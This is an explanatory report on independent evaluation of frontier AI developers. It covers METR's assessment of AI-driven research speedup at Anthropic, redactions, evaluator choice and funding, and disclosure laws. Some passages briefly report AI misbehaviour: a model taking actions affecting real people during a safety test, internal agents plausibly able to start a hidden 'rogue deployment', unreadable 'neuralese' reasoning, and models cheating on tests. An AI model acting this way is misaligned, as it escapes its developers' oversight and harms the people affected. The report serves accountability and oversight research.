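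METR could compare the two versions because it was working inside Anthropic at the time. Using figures in the private report, it calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then. These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

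Anthropic's best guess was below two, so the public wording wasn't false, but it was misleading because it left out how close the estimate was to two and the company's own view that the true figure might be higher. Readers didn't learn this until METR reported it almost 12 weeks later, when the models in question were nearly four months out of date.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR's review of the August report was part of a larger investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that is roughly half a year of one person's time, far more than METR's ten-day tests of individual models.

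The team held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models. It also had data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and employee surveys. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR's report that also lists metrics from different stages of training, the company's own analyses of the speedup and forecasts for a future model.

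METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores for them. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Even so, Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected.

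Other reviews of the August report drew on much less evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different section for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version, and called their work "relatively lightweight". Such reviewers can find gaps in the reasoning but have no other data from the company to check the numbers against.

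### Comparing two slopes

METR's main public measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR plotted the scores against time and fitted one trend to the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to the period since. The speedup is the ratio of their slopes:

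speedup = points gained per year after ÷ points gained per year before

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user refits METR's chart using a recent trend of about 29 points a year. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speedup, which would make the earlier trend about 15.3 points a year (29/1.9). At that earlier pace, Anthropic would have needed nearly two years to make the progress it made in the past year.

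For a model the company never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access. This put internal and public models on the same timeline. Mowshowitz reports that including the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Including them also weakened another explanation, that the Mythos models were a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. Someone who had data only on the public models would have found that explanation more convincing.

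METR's estimate depends heavily on how it analyzed the data:

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

According to Brinsa, the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The alternative analyses made different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide than the interval to how much uncertainty remains when only the benchmarks are used.

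The lower figure of 1.4 is hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and the team wasn't unanimous. Its conclusion covered only well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. AP (2026) summarized it as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds broader and more certain. The threshold concerns overall progress, and faster gains on benchmarks may not carry over to open-ended work.

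Because METR published a chart, outsiders could at least try other trend lines. A commenter, dprkay, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw it. Allowing for both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards gave a speedup of 1.63, and starting the steeper slope ten weeks later gave 1.69. These are quick refits of a few noisy points, but they show that a careful reader could get a figure well below two from the same chart. Even so, dprkay suspected that the pace had recently doubled, after being closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

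### Why 1.97 can't establish "below 2"

A speedup of 1.97 is only 1.5% below two. The indicator behind it isn't public, but the AECI slopes show how small that difference is. If the recent slope is 29 points a year, an earlier slope of 14.7 gives a ratio of 1.97, and one of 14.5 gives exactly two. Over the 19 months of the earlier period, those two earlier slopes differ by about a third of a point.

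The scores aren't nearly precise enough to detect this. dprkay noticed two pairs of models on METR's chart that seemed to be different versions of the same model, and the scores within each pair differed by 1.6 or 1.7 points. Choosing one version instead of the other could change a score by about five times the difference that separates the two ratios.

It's also possible to estimate roughly how likely a true speedup below two would be. Suppose that the 1.97 had about the same relative uncertainty as METR's later AECI estimate. Uncertainty in a ratio is easier to handle with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error of the logarithm is approximately

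(ln 2.8 − ln 1.5)/3.92 ≈ 0.16

The distance from 1.97 to two on this scale is

ln 2 − ln 1.97 ≈ 0.015

The central estimate is about a tenth of a standard error below two. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, and nothing else is known about the speedup, the chance that the true figure is below two is about 54%. The central estimate would have to be about 1.54 or lower for that chance to reach 95%.

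METR's interval isn't perfectly symmetrical even on a logarithmic scale, so the 54% is only a rough guide. Anthropic also had a reason to lean further towards "below two", because it believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low. If it was right, the chance that the speedup was below two was somewhat better than even. But Anthropic said in the same report that the speedup might plausibly exceed two.

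Whether an estimate like this counts as crossing the threshold depends on the burden of proof. If Anthropic must act only when it is confident that the speedup has reached two, an estimate of 1.97 isn't enough. If it must act unless it is confident that the speedup is *below* two, even an estimate of 1.6 is too close to two to justify not acting. The second rule suits an early warning better, because a company that waits for certainty may get the warning months after the acceleration began. A policy could avoid this dispute by stating a probability, for example that the threshold counts as crossed once the developer thinks there is a 25% chance of a doubling.

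### How much of the speedup came from AI

Even a clear doubling wouldn't meet Anthropic's threshold if it came only from more computing power or staff. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

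The guess can affect whether the threshold is crossed. A speedup of 1.9 adds 0.9 times the old rate. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or about 0.7, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. In Cotra's summary of the policy, overall progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause. Someone who thought AI had to produce the whole doubling would conclude that Anthropic was further from the threshold.

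Employees gave METR different explanations for the speedup. One researcher said that trying out an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so people skipped some experiments, but with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that the staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested another cause, which is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems at length. AI agents were probably too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025.

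This objection is good because it doesn't depend on secret data. As nostalgebraist points out, the change in Anthropic's pace is visible in the ordinary Epoch index. The objection could also explain why Anthropic's faster pace has lasted, since OpenAI's did too. METR partly agrees with it, because METR thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, but disagrees about what is sustaining the pace now. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speedup, so readers can't tell how well those reasons answer the objection.

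Employees' estimates of their own productivity don't settle whether the threshold has been reached either. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also measured individual speed rather than the company's progress. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, explains how the two might be consistent.

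In her model, capabilities improve through more training compute and through algorithms that use it more efficiently. If each normally contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

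Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor. Making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra thinks it may take about ten times as much today, because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas.

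Reviewers can also run the same model in reverse, starting from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. Four times as much labor doubles the speed of algorithmic progress (√4 = 2). If algorithms normally contribute half of all progress, the overall pace rises by a factor of 0.5 + 2 × 0.5, or 1.5. A company could therefore truthfully say that AI had made its staff four times as productive and that it was still well below the threshold. A twelvefold gain would give a factor of about 2.2, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

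METR found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. However, researchers told METR that there were "signs of life" and that such contributions could come soon. The finding gives some support to METR's view that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but the researchers' comments are a reason not to rely on that view for long.

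Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with much of what METR had found. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic had said that same week, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR thought the company might plausibly have crossed it by mid-July, and Cotra concluded from the public evidence that it already had. She hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, so like other readers she had to rely on her colleagues' judgement of the evidence in it.

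## Redaction, selection and payment of vetted evaluators

Readers of METR's November assessment had to trust METR's judgement because Anthropic had removed much of the evidence. Such redaction is the most visible way a developer can shape what outsiders publish about it. A developer also chooses its evaluators and can limit what they ask. Some agreements let the developer block a finished report, or withdraw before the public learns that it took part.

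### Choosing the evaluator

Even a government institute may need a developer's consent to test a model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had declined, as it was free to do, to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute, presumably UK AISI. Five weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported that Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people during one of the institute's tests. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding a critic, and UK AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

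Developers also decide what makes an evaluator suitable. In its October update, Anthropic asked for expertise in assessing frontier models and for independence, which it said rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. These criteria are reasonable, but an embedded evaluator will struggle to be operationally independent. A team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its laptops and with data that only Anthropic can supply can't do its job without the company's cooperation.

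### Four companies and a fixed questionnaire

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes in unusual detail how an outside evaluator's findings reach the public. The report covers a pilot that ran from 16 February to 16 March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about the model's abilities, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. METR assessed each company as a whole, so it didn't have to wait for a model launch.

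Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process for METR, later described its limits on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. METR gathered much of its information with a questionnaire, and every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of AI acting against its developers' wishes, so METR had to plan its argument before seeing the evidence. It could ask, for instance, whether a model's design let it think in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read, instead of English. All four companies said they didn't use such designs. But METR couldn't make an open-ended request like "describe your training process in detail", which might have revealed a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

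A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owner which doors might be unlocked. Even an honest owner can mention only the doors they know about. Lawyers and communications staff also reviewed the answers before METR received them. They may have corrected careless mistakes, but they had little reason to volunteer a detail that would prompt another question.

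For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the information for the Frontier Risk Report. In an earlier, stricter project, the METR employee who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal systems couldn't even tell his manager how the work was going. Once the companies had finished their redactions, METR could consult more people about the Frontier Risk Report, and they raised many considerations that the small group hadn't thought of. By then it was probably too late to ask new questions based on them. Secrecy can therefore weaken a report even if the company redacts nothing important, because the evaluators get less help interpreting the information.

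### From private report to public page

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. The company could have METR remove a fact or include it without naming the company. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before it planned to publish. METR presented the draft as a notice rather than a request for approval, but made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

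The report came out in May. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have kept a large one hidden or running against a determined effort by the company.

Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval. In the pilot no company had the right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement. OpenAI, for example, could have objected to the overall conclusion during the final week but couldn't have stopped publication.

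However, each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. A company could have read an alarming private report about itself and left, and the public might never have known that it had taken part. Companies with the most to hide would have had the most reason to leave. The four named companies evidently stayed, but readers can't tell whether another company joined and left. If a company isn't named, METR may never have asked it, or the company may have refused or withdrawn after seeing the results.

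METR also didn't mark every redaction, only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this was a subjective decision. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't note these redactions individually. It stated that, except where the report said otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That statement is useful only if METR judged importance correctly, and another researcher might have found one of the missing details more significant.

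METR said that its dependence on good relationships with the companies had influenced both its decision to offer the silent exit and its reluctance to push back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good editing, but including equally weak claims that flattered a company wouldn't have put a relationship at risk. If METR was stricter with the unflattering ones, its report would have been slightly too favorable to the companies even if every sentence in it was true.

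METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier to get four rivals to cooperate, but it left the public less able to tell which of them was managing the risk badly, information that a customer or regulator would particularly want.

METR stood by its conclusions, and its candor makes the report easier to interpret. But it warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It wanted future assessments, by METR or others, to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

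### What Anthropic removed in November

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the autumn assessment of AI's effect on its research. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

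METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing evidence. It listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had seen but couldn't publicly describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe at all without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

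These details mattered because a critic trying to decide whether AI or something else caused the speedup would want to know how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving and what was holding its researchers back. METR's published benchmark scores help establish that progress sped up, but not why. METR therefore had to ask readers to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. If METR had relied on one decisive number, a second evaluator could have confirmed the conclusion by checking that number. Because the evidence was so ambiguous, it would have been more useful for many people with different assumptions to examine it, but the redactions prevented that.

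Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its redactions to suppress an unwelcome conclusion. It let METR publish the finding that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, as *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported. But a company can also make an unwelcome conclusion look weaker by redacting the evidence for it and leaving in the evidence against it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic did this, but only someone who had read both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report could rule it out.

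According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

His argument has some force. If a report warns that AI research is accelerating dangerously and also shows rivals how to accelerate it, publishing it in full may increase the danger. But withholding those details also helps Anthropic stay ahead. Safety and commercial advantage are both reasons to make the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each one contributed. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. A year earlier, in its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage, METR had gone further and found the redactions justified on balance.

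One way to separate the two reasons is to ask for the evidence on behalf of people who don't build AI models. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to request the unredacted report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

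Byrne replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognized the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of a publication, but said this didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence. That answers Anthropic's stated reason well, since a parliamentary committee is not a competing AI developer. Anthropic could still object that every extra reader makes a leak more likely. It would then need to explain why it can't reduce that risk enough, for example by letting members read the report on its premises.

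### The end of the veto

The November redactions were extensive, but METR had more control over publication than under some of its other agreements. OpenAI had a legal right to block some conclusions in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's critical review in May. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October, or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes to the wording and method after Anthropic commented.

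A company's veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because the evaluator may soften the draft to avoid a dispute. Vetoes also make the public record misleading, because readers see only the reports the company allowed. Ten published reviews with no redactions would reassure readers who didn't know that the company had blocked five others.

METR set out a different approach on 14 October, which it applied in the acceleration assessment. A developer may be able to redact non-public information, but METR can disclose that the developer did so and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. Readers still can't see that evidence, but the disclosure stops them from mistaking a heavily redacted argument for a complete one.

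Anthropic announced its own terms the next day. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that quotes the announcement, reports that Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's publications. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, such as customer data, confidential communications with lawyers, and information about the architecture of its models. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

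| Work or agreement | Could the developer stop publication? | What could it redact? | What METR said or could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but it could leave before approving its own information | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted those it considered highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Yes | Any part of the review | METR said there were none |
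| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | METR controlled its conclusions | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| Terms Anthropic announced in October 2026 | No | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Also whether METR thinks they were justified |

The right to redact "any non-public information" in the November assessment was much broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. The assessment began in August, so Anthropic and METR may have agreed its terms before the new policy existed. It's also unclear how much the policy would have changed the redactions. If its "architecture" category covers only neural network design, Anthropic might have had to leave in its estimates of algorithmic progress. If another category in the policy covers anything that could help a rival train a better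 model, the redactions might have been almost the same.

METR's right to call a redaction unjustified is valuable mainly if METR is willing to use it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even without the veto, Anthropic can still choose another evaluator next time.

### Donations, free tokens and fees

METR doesn't charge for its assessments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens. METR uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. In the acceleration assessment, it used the tokens mostly to analyze data.

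Free tokens can save an evaluator a lot of money. ARC Prize's four standard runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $152,000, and METR tests many models on much longer tasks. METR could probably pay for much of its testing, though. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough for more than 450 sets of runs like ARC Prize's. But METR can't use donations to buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records, so even a well-funded evaluator that takes no fees has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

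Relying on donors has its own drawbacks. They may lose interest if an evaluator reports year after year that nothing alarming has happened, or if its work looks inconclusive. In a progress report, METR told its supporters that the Frontier Risk Report was more rigorous than any earlier independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development. It didn't mention the silent exit there, though it discussed it openly in the Frontier Risk Report. But METR isn't assessing its donors, which gives them one advantage over developers as a source of money.

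Personal ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. Accountants who have lived with or dated the people they audit generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks a similar rule would probably require METR to recuse itself.

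METR disclosed a more specific conflict in November. One member of the acceleration team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This was a sensible precaution, but such conflicts will recur because frontier developers often want to hire the people best qualified to evaluate them.

Gyges also argued that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The argument about authority is hard to dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove a supervisor it finds difficult, whereas Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic on an important question, seven weeks after Gyges wrote, is some evidence against the broader charge. An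 evaluator with close ties to a company can still be honest about it, though this takes more courage than it would without those ties.

Hired auditors have a more direct financial conflict. Six companies promised under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors, and those companies will be the auditors' clients. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If publishing a harsh report at the start raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, it costs the firm $8 million in expected fees. The firm may publish anyway, because a scandal over a lenient report would damage its reputation with other clients. But a scandal is uncertain and may be years away, while the developer can decline to renew the contract next year.

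### Why developers may prefer a lenient evaluator

A developer has good commercial reasons to prefer an evaluator that is slow to warn of danger. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold can delay a launch, require expensive protections or frighten investors, while a reassuring finding from a respected outsider helps sell the model.

Letting a developer choose among evaluators' estimates can produce misleading results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose AI has exactly doubled the pace of a developer's research, and five evaluators independently estimate the speedup. Each estimate is equally likely to be above or below two. The chance that all five are above two is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, so a developer that could see every estimate and pick one would almost always find one below its threshold of two. If the estimates had the same relative uncertainty as METR's benchmark measurement,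 the lowest of the five would typically be about 1.7.

Developers usually have to choose an evaluator before they see its results, but they can read its earlier reports. One evaluator might say that a developer has crossed a threshold only when the evidence is overwhelming, while another might say so at a 25% probability. The two could agree on every number and still reach opposite verdicts, so a developer that wanted to avoid extra safeguards could choose the first. Being able to leave an evaluation without disclosing it is even more useful to such a developer, because it can see the actual findings before deciding whether to stay.

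Over time, this could also shift work from strict evaluators to lenient ones. Strict firms would have less experience to show the next client, and lenient firms would grow. This could happen without anyone offering a bribe or asking for a particular result.

### Accreditation, pooled funding and assignment

Accreditation is one proposed remedy. A public or professional body would set minimum standards for evaluators' expertise, methods and conflicts of interest, and would withdraw its approval from those that broke them. Accreditation could keep out incompetent firms and might require disclosures like METR's about the job offer. But a developer could still choose the most lenient firm on the approved list.

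Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use, and the fund would pay the evaluators. An evaluator would then no longer lose its fee by displeasing the company it was assessing, but it could lose the work if that company still chose its own evaluator.

A third party could therefore assign evaluators to developers, by lottery or by expertise. In the example of the five estimates, a random choice would give a figure centred on two instead of 1.7. Evaluators would also gain less from a reputation for leniency, because developers couldn't reward it. Assignment works best with pooled funding, and with accreditation to decide who can enter the lottery.

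The main practical difficulty is that few organizations can do this work. If only three groups understand how to assess AI research inside a frontier developer, and one has conflicts of interest, a lottery won't provide much independence. Developers would also have to trust strangers with some of their most valuable secrets, which is a reasonable concern. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believed they hadn't reached anything sensitive. Assigning an evaluator would also achieve little if the developer could refuse to admit it or could withdraw at any time, as in the Frontier Risk Report.

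Firms that sell AI audits have a business interest in this debate, because compulsory audits would bring them customers and strict accreditation might keep out cheaper competitors. They may be right that every developer needs an audit, but their arguments deserve the same scrutiny as a developer's claim that voluntary checks are enough. METR isn't selling anything, but it too would gain influence and access if more companies had to admit evaluators.

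Publishing the evidence would make evaluators easier to judge, however they are paid. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that outside scientists should generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators explain their evidence and methods, other researchers can see which ones are competent and tough, and developers will find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

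Cotra was partly describing standards she wanted her own employer to meet. She acknowledged that evaluators can't publish everything, because they have limited time and companies will insist on some redactions. For example, METR's August report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it had used. Cotra still thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. In November, METR's readers couldn't do the same for its conclusion that AI had caused most of Anthropic's speedup.

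## What laws and agreements give outside researchers

Most of the access described so far is voluntary, so a developer can refuse or end it. California, New York and the European Union now have laws on what frontier developers must disclose, and in September 2026 six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. The laws and the accord give outsiders more information, but none gives independent researchers a legal right to test a frontier model.

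Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) creates a similar right for research on social networks and other large online platforms. The table compares the instruments as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | What companies disclose | To whom and when | What an independent researcher can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, model reports, risks from internal use, serious incidents | Frameworks and model reports to the public, the latter by release; the rest to a state office | Compare the public documents with the released model; report an incident |
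| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks, risk documents, serious incidents | The public and state regulators | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Technical documents, serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, on request or after an incident | Evaluate a model if the Commission appoints them |
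| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | A full report on each of the most advanced models | The AI Office, normally by launch | Apply to become an external evaluator |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December | Findings of internal teams and outside auditors | A committee of the company's board; no date for auditors to finish | Nothing, unless a company hires them |
| DSA, Article 40 | In force for large platforms | Platform data relevant to risks in the EU | Approved researchers, after a regulator's request | Analyze the data and publish the results |

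### California's public and private reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities and decides whether to release a model. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

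The developer must also publish a report by the time it releases each new frontier model. The report summarizes the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

SB 53 would have changed the dispute over Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it has no exception for experimental releases. If Google did the same now with a model above the law's computing threshold, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That is little for a company of Google's size, and only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the law's "large" category. Still, a legal duty is harder to drop than a promise, and Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gave this as a reason to put such disclosures into law, since companies could otherwise withdraw them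 as models became more powerful.

The computing threshold also limits a developer's freedom to decide that a model doesn't merit a report, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. But outsiders rarely know how much computing a company used, and better training methods could let a company build a leading model below the threshold. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

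SB 53 has very different rules for internal use, which require a large developer to send summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish anonymized annual reports on serious incidents, but the law doesn't require similar reports on the internal-use summaries. This part of the law therefore gives academics no information about what a company's best unreleased model can do.

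The legislature's reason was that disclosing the information might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair reason to keep some details private, but it hardly justifies hiding how many assessments the office received or whether any company reported that a model had crossed a threshold.

Developers can redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. This gives every reader a weaker form of the protection METR negotiated with Anthropic, which let METR tell readers about redactions. Developers must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the public one.

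The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Accurate but incomplete statements, such as Anthropic's public claim that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, will be hard to judge. A researcher who considers such a statement misleading can complain to the Attorney General, but only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

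SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but not to give them any particular access. Its new whistleblower protections cover employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. The team embedded at Anthropic works for METR, so those protections don't seem to cover its members.

The law also includes a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that might eventually benefit academics. Free computing could help with some tests, although testers would still have to pay the developer to use a model that runs only on the developer's servers. The plan goes ahead only if the legislature funds it.

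### New York and federal preemption

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and on 27 March 2026 signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk says that from 1 January 2027, developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the state now identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

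The main difference for researchers may be that New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services, will have broad powers to write rules as well as enforce them. The department might be able to require details that system cards often omit, such as the number of questions in a test, without a new law, but it is not yet clear whether it will.

The federal government opposes both state laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The White House has since proposed that Congress override state AI laws. A July copy of AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed that proposal as not enacted, and Congress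 was still at an impasse in late September, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker federal one, researchers could lose their legal guarantee of a public report at launch.

### The full report that goes to Brussels

The EU's AI Act is binding, but most leading developers follow a voluntary code that explains how to comply with it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't listed, so it has to show its compliance another way.

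The safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) requires a Model Report much fuller than a typical system card. A signatory must give all the test results relevant to the most serious risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests and tried to bring out the model's full ability. It must justify its decision to proceed and say what would invalidate that justification. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

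The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Readers can check these for problems that a score doesn't show, but five samples can easily be too few to reveal them. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, there is about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five would show it. A reader would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for more samples.

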